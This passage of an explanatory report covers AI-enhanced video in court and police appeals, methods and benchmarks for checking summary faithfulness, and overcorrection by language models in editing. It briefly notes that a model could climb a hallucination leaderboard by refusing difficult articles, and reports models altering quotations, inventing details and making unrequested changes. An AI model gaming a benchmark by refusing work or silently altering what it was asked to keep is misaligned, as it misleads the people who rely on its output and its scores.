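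The judge also gave reasons that don't depend on *Frye*. Washington's Evidence Rule 702 requires expert evidence to be reliable and helpful to the jury, and Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, quotes the judge's objection that the enhanced video "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". Admitting the video also risked a long dispute about the software, a "trial within a trial".

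Both sides used the original clip. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he is serving life without parole. Losing the enhanced version may not have hurt his defence much, because another of his experts could work from the original.

A trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the defence had made a weak case for the software. Nobody had tested it on footage with known contents, so the judge had no error rate to consider. Another court might admit footage enhanced with a better-documented tool and presented by a trained analyst. But Resch, who writes for defence lawyers, knew of no published US decision approving generative enhancement as trial evidence.

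### What forensic analysts may do

Forensic analysts enhance footage by adjusting brightness and contrast and enlarging frames. Enlarging a frame fourfold in each dimension produces sixteen pixels for each recorded one, whatever the method. The number of added pixels is therefore a weak objection by itself, although Resch recommends raising it in cross-examination. The important difference between methods is how they choose the pixels' values.

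Suppose a row has two pixels, with brightness 100 and 200, and an analyst doubles its width.

| Method | How it chooses the values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the closest recorded pixel | 100, 100, 200, 200 |
| Bilinear interpolation | Blends the closest recorded pixels according to distance | 100, 125, 175, 200 |
| Learned upscaling | Predicts values from patterns in its training pictures | Depends on the model and the rest of the picture |

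A third standard method, bicubic interpolation, fits a smooth curve through a larger group of pixels. All three are fixed formulas, so the other side's expert can repeat the calculation on the source file in a different program and check the result.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members come from US law enforcement agencies, published guidance on resizing in 2022. According to Casebriefs's summary of Fredericks's testimony, the group considers nearest neighbour the most accurate method for small objects, because it helps to preserve their shape and is less likely to mislead viewers about how much detail the camera recorded. The enlarged picture looks blocky, but an unclear letter on a blurred licence plate stays unclear. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation can mislead a little by making jagged edges look smooth, but they do so predictably. Unlike an AI model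 trained on many pictures of guns, they can't turn a dark smudge into a gun.

SWGDE warns that with machine learning it can be "challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to repeat them accurately. Careful records would solve part of this problem. If an analyst saves the software version, the settings and the random starting point, someone else with the same software can often produce the same picture. But a program like PULSE could return the same wrong face every time, so repeating a result only shows that the analyst reported the process correctly.

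Checking accuracy requires tests on footage with known contents and similar lighting, resolution and movement. Resch found no public forensic studies that establish how often consumer upscaling tools invent faces or misrepresent clothing, hand positions or weapons. SWGDE had not adopted a standard for generative enhancement either. In December 2024 the US Department of Justice recommended that developers of forensic AI tools document their training data and test for demographic bias. That information would have answered some of the questions that Racherbaeumer couldn't.

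Canadian judges have recent guidance on altered and synthetic evidence in general. The guidance is not binding and creates no new law, as Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. It advises judges to apply existing principles, such as reliability, chain of custody and the right to test evidence by cross-examination.

### Proposed rules for US federal courts

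In US federal courts, experts who rely on AI must meet the reliability test in Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) was concerned that a party could avoid this test by presenting AI output through a witness who had only run the software. The committee therefore drafted Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to AI output offered without an expert, if that output would count as expert testimony from a person.

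The committee published a version for comment in August 2025. Responses were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its redraft would normally require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, and would require advance notice to the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. It may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

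Rule 707 would not have covered the Puloka video even in a federal court, because the defence presented it through an expert. The rule would be more relevant if a police officer sharpened a suspect's face with a phone app and showed the result to a jury. The judge would first have to decide whether the sharpened picture was equivalent to expert testimony, which it arguably is, since it amounts to an opinion about what the blurred face looked like. If so, the committee suggests in its draft note that the judge consider whether the training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output.

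Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules of evidence are mostly adequate. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he sees a gap only where non-expert witnesses testify about AI output, and notes that the states haven't agreed on how to fill it.

A second draft, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated all or part of an item would have to present some evidence of this. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. This could help against a clip that someone had secretly enhanced, but would do little about one that a party openly described as enhanced. The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because few courts have dealt with deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had.

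### Sharpened pictures in police appeals

Rules of evidence don't control what the police post online. Weston (2026), in *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*, reports that Sheriff Drew Robinson's office in North Carolina published an AI-altered image to help identify people connected to a break-in at a speedway. The office withdrew the image, and Robinson announced that it would stop enhancing suspects' photographs with AI.

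Public appeals depend on people recognising a face. If the software has changed the face, people who know the suspect may not respond, and others may report an unrelated person who resembles the altered version. A blurred picture may bring in fewer calls, but it points less strongly to any one wrong person.

New Zealand police admitted in September 2026 that they had used AI on a photograph they posted to Facebook, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Cops admit using AI on pic posted to their Facebook*. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), drawing on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, explains that Auckland police had recovered a stolen Fender bass guitar worth $4,299. The bass looked too blurry in the photograph, so a staff member used AI to improve it, and the software added the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. Commenters mocked the police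 for putting such a high value on what looked like a $600 guitar.

The mistake did little harm, and it came to light quickly because many readers knew the brands and the shop knew which bass it had lost. An appeal for an unknown suspect has neither safeguard, because the police publish the picture to find out who the person is.

### Archive footage and remasters

Documentary makers have good reason to use upscaling, because some events survive only in footage that looks very poor on a modern screen, and audiences may not sit through an hour of it. Cizek, in *Detail Versus Fidelity*, gives the example of Jeremy Workman, who used Topaz to convert 25 hours of video from small digital cameras to 4K for *Secret Mall Apartment* (2024). The cameras recorded 240 rows of pixels and a 4K frame has 2,160, so even if the picture kept its proportions, the software had to produce 81 pixels for each recorded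 one. Michael Tucker upscaled older video for *The Army We Had*, a short documentary that The New York Times published in 2023. Neither filmmaker disclosed the upscaling in the film or its credits.

Cizek, a documentary maker, interviewed Eric Yang, the chief executive of Topaz Labs, about the practice. Yang acknowledged that no tool can recover what was in front of the camera. He described a choice between detail and fidelity that closely matches the perception-distortion tradeoff. Topaz's high-fidelity models keep the recorded pixels and infer the ones between them from the surrounding texture. Its more creative models recognise what a picture shows, such as a man's face, and may change the existing texture to make the result look natural, so the man may no longer look like himself.

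Yang recommends the high-fidelity models for archive footage. He said customers mostly accept invented leaves on a tree, but not a changed face. This is a sensible priority for many films, but it leaves the software's users to decide what is background. A historian might care more about a shop sign or a badge than about the face beside it.

Topaz also plans to let users supply other pictures of a person in the footage. These would give the model real evidence about the face, which is better than relying on its training alone. The pictures still couldn't show how the person looked when the footage was shot, such as whether they were smiling or had a bruise.

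Yang said that Topaz strongly advises against forensic and medical uses. He recalled telling the defence in a murder case not to use the software, and said that "eventually they didn't". Cizek identifies this as the Washington case, but the defence in that case did try to use the enhanced video, and the judge blocked it.

Archivists object not only to wrong faces but also to the removal of grain, blur and uneven frame rates. These are evidence of how someone made a recording, and without them old footage can seem more complete than it is. Luke McKernan, then a moving-image curator at the British Library, made a related objection to the colourised First World War footage in Peter Jackson's *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018), arguing that adding colour increases the distance between the past and the present.

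Directors are entitled to revise their own feature films. Many viewers disliked the waxy skin in the 4K versions of James Cameron's *Aliens* and *True Lies*, but nobody relies on those films as a record of real events. People do rely on documentaries that way, and Robert Stone and Ondi Timoner have used Topaz to restore their own older ones. Any detail the software invented would be inaccurate even if the director approved the film's new look.

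### Disclosure and its limits

Cizek suggests that a narrator or the credits could tell viewers about enhancement, and that toolmakers could ask for this as standard practice. A credit at the end of a film would not reach someone who sees only a clip on social media. Topaz writes a note in the output file's metadata, but Yang conceded that users can easily remove it and that online platforms often do. He would also like technical safeguards such as watermarks, and hopes that another company will develop a tamper-proof record that Topaz can adopt.

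Even if an "enhanced with AI" label stays attached, viewers learn from it only that software changed the picture, not which parts are wrong. Someone looking at a sharp face can't tell from the label whether to distrust the nose, the scar or the whole likeness. They could have seen from the original blur how little anyone could know about all three.

Viewers may also be unable to disregard what they have seen. *Once the Jury Sees It, the Jury Can't Unsee It* makes this argument about deepfakes in court and urges judges to exclude falsified videos before jurors watch them. The article is an argument, not an experiment, so it can't establish how much a labelled enhancement would influence a jury. The concern is still plausible, particularly for a witness who saw the suspect only briefly and might later confuse the sharpened face with the one they remember.

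Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that courts should treat AI enhancement as a visual aid, like an animation of how an accident might have happened. The comparison is useful, but an enhanced video looks like a recording, while jurors can see that an animation isn't one. Filmmakers and lawyers can reduce the confusion by showing the original beside the enhanced version at the same size, and by following the old rule that restorers should mark their conjectures, for example with an outline around the reconstructed area. Police can ask witnesses for a description before showing them any enhanced picture, because afterwards it may be impossible to tell which details they remember from the event.

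## Checking summaries against their sources

Someone checking a summary has an advantage over a court examining enhanced footage, because the complete source is available. The usual method is to split the summary into pieces, compare each one with the source and report how much of the summary the source supports. Software now does most of this work, but it still makes many mistakes on hard cases, and a support score can't show what the summary left out.

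### A worked example

To check a summary against its source, a person or program first splits the summary into claims that can each be true or false on their own. The next step is to test whether the source entails each claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. The score is the number of entailed claims divided by the total number of claims.

Suppose a model has to summarise this invented notice:

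> The council has closed the Mill Street footbridge because inspectors found rust in two of its supports. Repairs will cost £80,000 and should finish in September. Until then, pedestrians can use the Quay Lane bridge, which has no step-free access.

The model writes:

> The council has closed the Mill Street footbridge because of rust, which forms when iron reacts with water and oxygen. The £80,000 repairs should finish in December. Pedestrians can use the Quay Lane bridge.

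| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The council has closed the Mill Street footbridge because of rust | Supported |
| Rust forms when iron reacts with water and oxygen | True, but absent from the source |
| The repairs will cost £80,000 | Supported |
| The repairs should finish in December | Contradicted |
| Pedestrians can use the Quay Lane bridge | Supported |

The source supports three of the five claims, so the score is 60%. That score depends partly on how finely the checker splits the text. If the closure and the reason for it count as separate claims, the source supports four of six, or 67%. Real sentences leave a lot of room for such choices. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) used a language model to split more than 10,000 summary sentences and got about five claims from each.

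Many benchmarks use a stricter rule and count a summary as unfaithful if it contains a single unsupported claim. This penalises long summaries. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with five claims fails about 5% of the time and one with fifteen fails about 14% of the time.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

In 2020 Maynez and colleagues at Google divided hallucinations in summaries into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the source, as the December date does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, like the remark about how rust forms. These correspond roughly to alterations and additions, and neither covers omissions.

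The models of that time hallucinated in more than 70% of their one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article, and over 90% of these additions were false. But about three-quarters of the human-written reference summaries also contained unsupported material. Each reference was the article's opening sentence, which often included facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat.

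Today's models make far fewer such errors, so the results depend more on how evaluators treat true facts that the source doesn't state. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus that mentions his green jackets. A summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the winner receives a green jacket would call this supported, but another reader might not.

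Ding and colleagues gave a separate label to claims that follow from the source only with outside knowledge. They built a benchmark, VeriGray, from 412 summaries, and two annotators labelled all 2,044 sentences. About 15% of the sentences were unfaithful and another 9% depended on outside knowledge. The unfaithful share was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

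Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) argue in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to human writers, who more often add true background on purpose. They compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When they checked claims against outside sources, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When they checked against the source alone, the human summaries fell below the models' average only in the science news collection, one of five.

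That collection was also the only one whose instructions invited explanations of technical terms. The instructions for the other four forbade outside information, so a true addition there was still unfaithful. Checking a summary against outside sources shows only whether it is true. The remark about rust would suit a version of the notice for schoolchildren, but it doesn't belong in a plain summary for residents. A checker that reports contradictions and additions separately lets the user decide whether the additions matter.

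### Four kinds of checker

Entailment models are neural networks trained to predict whether one passage implies another. Early ones worked on pairs of sentences, so checkers compared each summary sentence with each source sentence and combined the scores. This can fail when the evidence is spread over several source sentences. The later model AlignScore compares summary sentences with larger chunks of the source. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that AlignScore's training data came from seven tasks and included 4.7 million examples.

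Question-answering checkers write questions based on the summary and answer each one from the summary and then from the source. For the notice, the question "When should the repairs finish?" gets the answers December and September, which reveals the error. A reader can easily see what went wrong, but the method misses any error its questions don't cover.

Small fact-checking models are trained specifically to detect unsupported claims. A larger model wrote training examples for one of them, MiniCheck, because hand-labelled examples are scarce. MiniCheck's biggest version has seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Another checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from the company Vectara, has an open version with only 110 million. Such models need so little computing power that a company can run them on every summary it produces.

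General language models can also act as judge models. They need no special training and can generate explanations for their decisions, but they cost more to run and their results depend on the wording of the instructions.

### Agreement with people on hard cases

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared several checkers on FaithBench, a deliberately difficult benchmark. Its creators chose 75 articles whose summaries earlier checkers had disagreed about most, and people labelled ten models' summaries of each.

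The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of faithful texts that a checker passes and the percentage of unfaithful texts that it catches. Guessing scores 50%. Both studies excluded the ambiguous cases from these results.

| Checker | Kind | FaithBench, whole summaries | FaithBench, claim by claim | VeriGray, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFusE | Entailment | | | 46.8% |
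| AlignScore-large | Entailment | 50.3% | 62.8% | |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Small fact-checker | 52.6% | 66.7% | |
| MiniCheck 7B | Small fact-checker | 55.7% | 60.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | Judge model | 65.9% | 65.3% | |
| o3-mini-high | Judge model | 68.8% | 67.4% | |
| GPT-5 | Judge model | | | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 with web pages | Judge model | | | 83.6% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped the smaller checkers considerably on FaithBench but made little difference to the judge models. HHEM's score for whole summaries may be unfairly low, because its disagreements with other checkers helped determine which articles went into the benchmark. The checkers did better on easier collections, but all averaged below 78% across the four collections that Tamber and colleagues used. Neither study tested a question-answering checker.

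GPT-5 did much better than MiniCheck on VeriGray, though it still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences, and about 30% of the sentences it flagged were faithful. It may also have had a small advantage, because Ding and colleagues used it and four other judge models to find possible mistakes in the human labels. Annotators reviewed these and made the final decisions, but GPT-5's output could have influenced some of them. Newer judge models may be more accurate than any in the table.

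A user can get better results by trusting an AI judge only where it is confident. Ding and colleagues accepted only the sentences that GPT-5, with web pages available to it, marked as explicitly supported. Fewer than 4% of these were unfaithful. They made up more than 60% of all the sentences, and a person could check the rest.

Tamber and colleagues raised the accuracy of o3-mini-high on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0% by first showing it nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people had marked in them. With these examples, the model caught 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. This method, called FaithJudge, is useful for testing new models on a fixed set of articles. It can't be used on a new document, because nobody has yet marked the errors in other summaries of it.

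### What a leaderboard measures

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. For the first version, recorded in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the company gave each model 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and used HHEM to check the summaries. It calculated hallucination rates from the 831 documents that every model summarised. By August 2025 many models had rates below 2%, which made it hard to tell them apart.

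Vectara replaced the documents in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, covering subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Under the new instructions, models must use only the passage, make no inferences and keep the summary within 20% of the original length. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5. A separate answer rate measures how often a model produced a summary, because a model could otherwise rank higher by refusing difficult articles.

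The rates rose sharply for some models. GPT-5 had a rate of 1.4% on the old board at its high reasoning setting and more than 10% on the new one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, rose only from 2.9% to 3.3% and took first place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were also above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model today.

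Vectara found more hallucinations in summaries of long or complex articles. It also noted high hallucination rates in several reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These models may add more of their own conclusions, which the instructions forbid even when correct. The published rates don't separate sensible inferences from invented facts.

The checker's mistakes also affect the results. Suppose it catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. A model that is unfaithful in 3% of its summaries would then appear to be unfaithful in 7.3%, and a model with a true rate of 10% would appear to have a rate of 12.5%. The order is still right, but only because the checker treats both models alike. If it wrongly flags one model's summaries more often because of their style, it could reverse the order of two models with similar rates.

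Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The company sells both HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the test. The leaderboard is reasonable for identifying models that hallucinate a lot, but a difference of one or two percentage points near the top means little.

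### Averaging Bias

Researchers judge a checker by its agreement with human labels, but those labels are sometimes wrong. *FaithLens* cites an audit by Seo and colleagues of two widely used collections, LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, which found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Most benchmarks ask people for one verdict per summary and assume that a single unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people instead approve summaries that are mostly right, which would make the labels systematically too lenient.

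To test this, they had five open language models judge every sentence in about 22,000 summaries from four benchmarks. They combined the sentence scores by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the average. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0 using the minimum and 0.67 using the average. They then calculated which method correlated better with each benchmark's labels.

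If annotators follow the strict rule, the minimum should correlate better than the average, provided the judge models are accurate enough. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a perfect summary, the minimum falls from 1 to 0 but the average falls only a little, so with an inaccurate judge the average would correlate better even if the labels were perfect. The researchers therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand, calculated how many judge errors the test could tolerate, and found that all five judges made fewer.

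| Benchmark | Judges for which the average correlated better | Approved summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The last column comes from a manual review of up to 25 approved summaries per benchmark. Across the benchmarks, 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful, so some approved summaries contained errors.

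The evidence about how people judge is weaker than it looks in the table. HaluEval shows the clearest statistical difference, but Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator, so it may tell us little about human habits. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences the researchers labelled by hand were unclear or fragments. The two rules differ only for summaries that mix faithful and unfaithful sentences, which made up just 4% of the summaries in that sample. The researchers also served as the reviewers.

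A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it used human labels for individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues split 10,270 sentences from two other collections, TofuEval and MSumBench, into smaller claims and repeated the comparison. The average correlated better with the human labels for all five judges on both collections. All five agreed that at least one claim was unsupported in 13.9% of the approved TofuEval sentences and 9.8% of the approved MSumBench sentences, though some of these flags may be wrong.

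The researchers call this tendency Averaging Bias. Annotators may be overlooking small errors, though, rather than knowingly tolerating them as the name suggests. An annotator who has some chance of missing each error is more likely to approve a summary with one error than a summary with five, which would produce much the same correlations. Clearer instructions would help if annotators are tolerating errors, but if they are missing them, each claim should be labelled separately.

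Either way, a benchmark with these labels favours lenient checkers over strict ones. A checker loses a point for finding a real error in an approved summary and gains one for missing it. High agreement with people can therefore mean that a checker misses the same errors they do. FaithBench and VeriGray should have less of this problem, since their annotators marked particular phrases or sentences, but the follow-up shows that even sentence-level labels can miss errors. Developers who use lenient checkers as training rewards risk teaching models the same leniency.

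### Misleading summaries made of supported claims

Even a perfect claim-by-claim check misses omissions. The summary of the council notice doesn't mention that the Quay Lane bridge has no step-free access, so a wheelchair user could make a wasted journey.

A summary can also mislead through emphasis, even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a report on a new school timetable describes better attendance in one paragraph and lower exam results in the next five. A summary that gave attendance three sentences and exams half a sentence would leave readers with the wrong idea of the report. A checker could compare how much space each topic gets in the source and the summary, but the right balance depends on what the reader needs.

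Overgeneralisation means stating a finding more broadly than the source does. If a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults with arthritis, a summary might say that the drug reduces arthritis pain. The source doesn't entail this, because the drug may not work for other patients. But checkers and human annotators can easily miss the overgeneralisation, because the two statements share most of their words and many readers would accept the second.

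In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek. They looked for three changes in the summaries: dropping the limits on who or what a result applied to, turning a past-tense result into a present-tense generalisation, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

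Most of the models overgeneralised even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did so in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models did comparatively well. Asking for accuracy seemed to cause more overgeneralisation than simply asking for a summary. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones.

In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of probabilities is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 10% of the human summaries contained one, for example, about 35% of the models' summaries would, which is 3.5 times as many.

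The effects are large, but the measure is strict about wording. Scientists themselves often use the present tense for established results, and a reader who sees "the drug reduces pain" may not take it to mean every patient. The study shows that the models changed the stated scope of the findings, which makes a summary less faithful, but it doesn't show how often readers were misled.

The ten models are now old, and Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison is only a partial update because it didn't measure scope separately. Across its five collections, people rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 higher than the models' for faithfulness and informativeness. They rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly higher than the human writers for coherence. The models' remaining errors were most common in claims that required reasoning or combining information. Generalising from a study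 requires both, so newer models may well still overgeneralise, but finding out would require repeating Peters and Chin-Yee's test on them.

### Summary errors and sourcing errors in news answers

AI assistants that answer questions about the news have to find articles before summarising them. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages.

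They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, were the most common, affecting 31%. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. These two figures add up to more than 45%, so some answers had both kinds of problem. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

An answer can be correct and still have a sourcing error, such as a link to an article that never mentions the fact it is cited for. The reader then can't verify the fact, and a newspaper may get the credit or blame for something it didn't publish. Similarly, only some of the accuracy problems are summary errors. An assistant that finds a two-year-old article and summarises it faithfully can still give an outdated answer. Checking the answer against the article wouldn't reveal this problem, because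 the error was in the search.

An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, came closer to measuring how faithful the summaries were. The BBC gave the same four assistants access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. In 19% of the answers that cited BBC content, the assistant introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% had been altered or came from somewhere other than the cited article. In one case, Gemini said that Britain's National Health Service advises people not to start vaping and recommends other ways to stop smoking. The health service does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit, so Gemini had failed to distinguish smokers from everyone else.

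The broadcasters' own staff graded the answers, and broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their journalism. The companies have since updated their assistants, so the percentages may no longer apply. The distinction between the two kinds of error remains useful because they have different remedies. Better search and citation can reduce sourcing errors, but preventing altered quotations requires a model that keeps closer to the text it has found.

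### Why support needs coverage

The easiest way to get a perfect support score is to copy sentences from the source, since every copied claim is supported. The copied sentences don't have to be important, so a summary of a murder trial could get a perfect score without mentioning the verdict.

To measure coverage, a person or a model lists the facts that a summary should contain, then tests whether the summary entails each one. For the council notice, suppose the list has four facts: the footbridge is closed, the repairs should finish in September, pedestrians can use the Quay Lane bridge, and the Quay Lane bridge has no step-free access.

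| Summary | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The summary in the worked example | 60% | 50% |
| A copy of the first sentence | 100% | 25% |
| A copy of the whole notice | 100% | 100% |
| "The Mill Street footbridge is closed for repairs, which should finish in September. Pedestrians can use the Quay Lane bridge, which has no step-free access." | 100% | 100% |

A test also needs a length limit, because copying the whole notice gets full marks on both measures without summarising anything. Even within that limit, a summary can copy a sentence reporting an accusation and leave out the next one, which reports that the accusation was withdrawn. The source fully supports that summary, but it is unfair to the accused. A coverage test would catch the omission if the list of facts included the withdrawal.

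In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026), a model writes several summaries of the same source, and the system builds a new summary from the best sentences in them. It scores each sentence for both relevance and support from the source, because a well-supported sentence can be peripheral to the main topic. With one model, the MiniCheck score for support on groups of news articles rose from 63.1 to 85.4 out of 100, but overlap with the human-written reference summaries fell.

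Lower overlap doesn't prove that the new summaries left out important facts, since a good summary can use different words or make different choices from the reference. People in a blind test rated the selected summaries higher for relevance and consistency, though slightly lower for coherence. A list of required facts would have shown more directly whether anything important was missing. On another benchmark, both versions of the system got a perfect score from the checker FaithLens, so it could no longer show which was better.

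Coverage scores depend on who lists the facts a summary should include. A cyclist might not care about step-free access, but it could be the most important fact in a notice for a wheelchair user. The person requesting a summary can reduce this uncertainty by saying who will read it and what they need to decide. Testers can have several people write lists independently and give the most weight to facts that appear on every list, as long as they also keep any rarely chosen fact whose omission could cause harm.

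## Unrequested changes to prose and office documents

An edited document, unlike a summary, should keep nearly all of the original. Researchers have measured unnecessary corrections in learners' essays for more than a decade, and they now also test models on ledgers, spreadsheets and slides. Current models still make many unrequested changes, though they make fewer when the instructions are precise.

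### Minimal and fluent corrections

There are two accepted ways to correct a sentence. A minimal edit fixes only grammar, spelling and punctuation. A fluency edit also rewrites phrases that are correct but sound unnatural. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) shows the difference with a sentence by a learner of English.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| The learner's | "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it." |
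| With minimal edits | "They just create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it." |
| With fluency edits | "They just create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it." |

The second version shows the learner which rules they broke. The third is more useful to someone about to publish the sentence.

Of the four programs that Napoles and colleagues tested, the one that did best at fluency edits came third on a standard test of minimal edits. It also changed the meaning of 15 of the 100 sentences they examined. One learner's remark about an advertisement became "First, please let me buy something bad."

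Tests of minimal editing compare a model's changes with those of a human corrector. Precision is the share of the model's changes that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's corrections that the model made. In 2014 the organisers of a competition at CoNLL, a conference on language processing, began combining the two in a score called F₀.₅, which gives precision twice the weight of recall. As *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains, researchers consider a wrong correction worse for a learner than a missed error. The formula is:

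F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Take an essay with ten errors and two models that correct it.

| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 6 | 9 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 1 |
| Unnecessary changes | 1 | 6 |
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| F₀.₅ | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The model that edits more scores slightly higher when unnecessary changes and missed errors are weighted equally, but far lower on F₀.₅, which weights an unnecessary change four times as heavily as a missed error.

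Language models tend to change more than they are asked to. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, asked seven models to fix the grammar and spelling in several thousand sentences, mostly by learners. With this simple prompt, only about 53% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes matched the reference corrections. The researchers then banned paraphrasing, added examples and a list of 25 permitted kinds of correction, and sent fifteen sentences at a time. The share of matching changes rose to 74%, and then to 82% when they replaced the list with plain descriptions of what to fix and what to leave alone. The final F₀.₅ score was 78.3 out of 100, almost the same as the 78.7 of the best model trained specially for the task.

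However, telling the models to make minimal edits lowered their recall by 6 to 22 percentage points in a separate comparison. The models also edited less when they received more sentences at once. Gemini left 34% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and just over 50% when it received 120 together. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a model with more text to process has less attention left for style, but they didn't test this explanation.

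Overcorrection is worst in text with few real errors. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, tested small open models on ordinary web pages. About four in five of the changes Llama 3.1 8B made didn't match the reference. The researchers then had the model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the changes that appeared in all eight versions. Corrections of real errors tend to recur because there are usually few ways to fix them, while stylistic changes vary. Precision rose from 20% to 38%, but recall fell from 62% to 33%.

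These scores make models look worse than they are, because many errors have more than one good correction. If a model's correction differs from the human's, the test counts both an unnecessary change and a missed error. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, reviewed 1,730 cases where a specially trained GPT-4o differed from the reference. Two AI judges decided the cases they agreed on, and two human judges decided the rest. Overall, the judges preferred the model's correction in 36% of cases and the reference in 26%, and rated the remaining 38% equal. Judges may prefer a smoother sentence even when the original needed no change, so some of the model's corrections rated equal or better may have been unnecessary.

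*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) proposes scoring the corrected sentence instead, by whether it fixes the original's errors and how it compares with other corrections, including full rewrites. That suits a writer who wants the best possible sentence, but one who asked only for grammar corrections still needs to know how much else has changed.

### Changes in the meaning of essays

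Unnecessary changes matter more if they alter what the writer is arguing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for such changes in 86 university students' essays about self-driving cars. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each student wrote a draft and revised it after feedback from an expert. The essays therefore show what people changed in their own work without AI.

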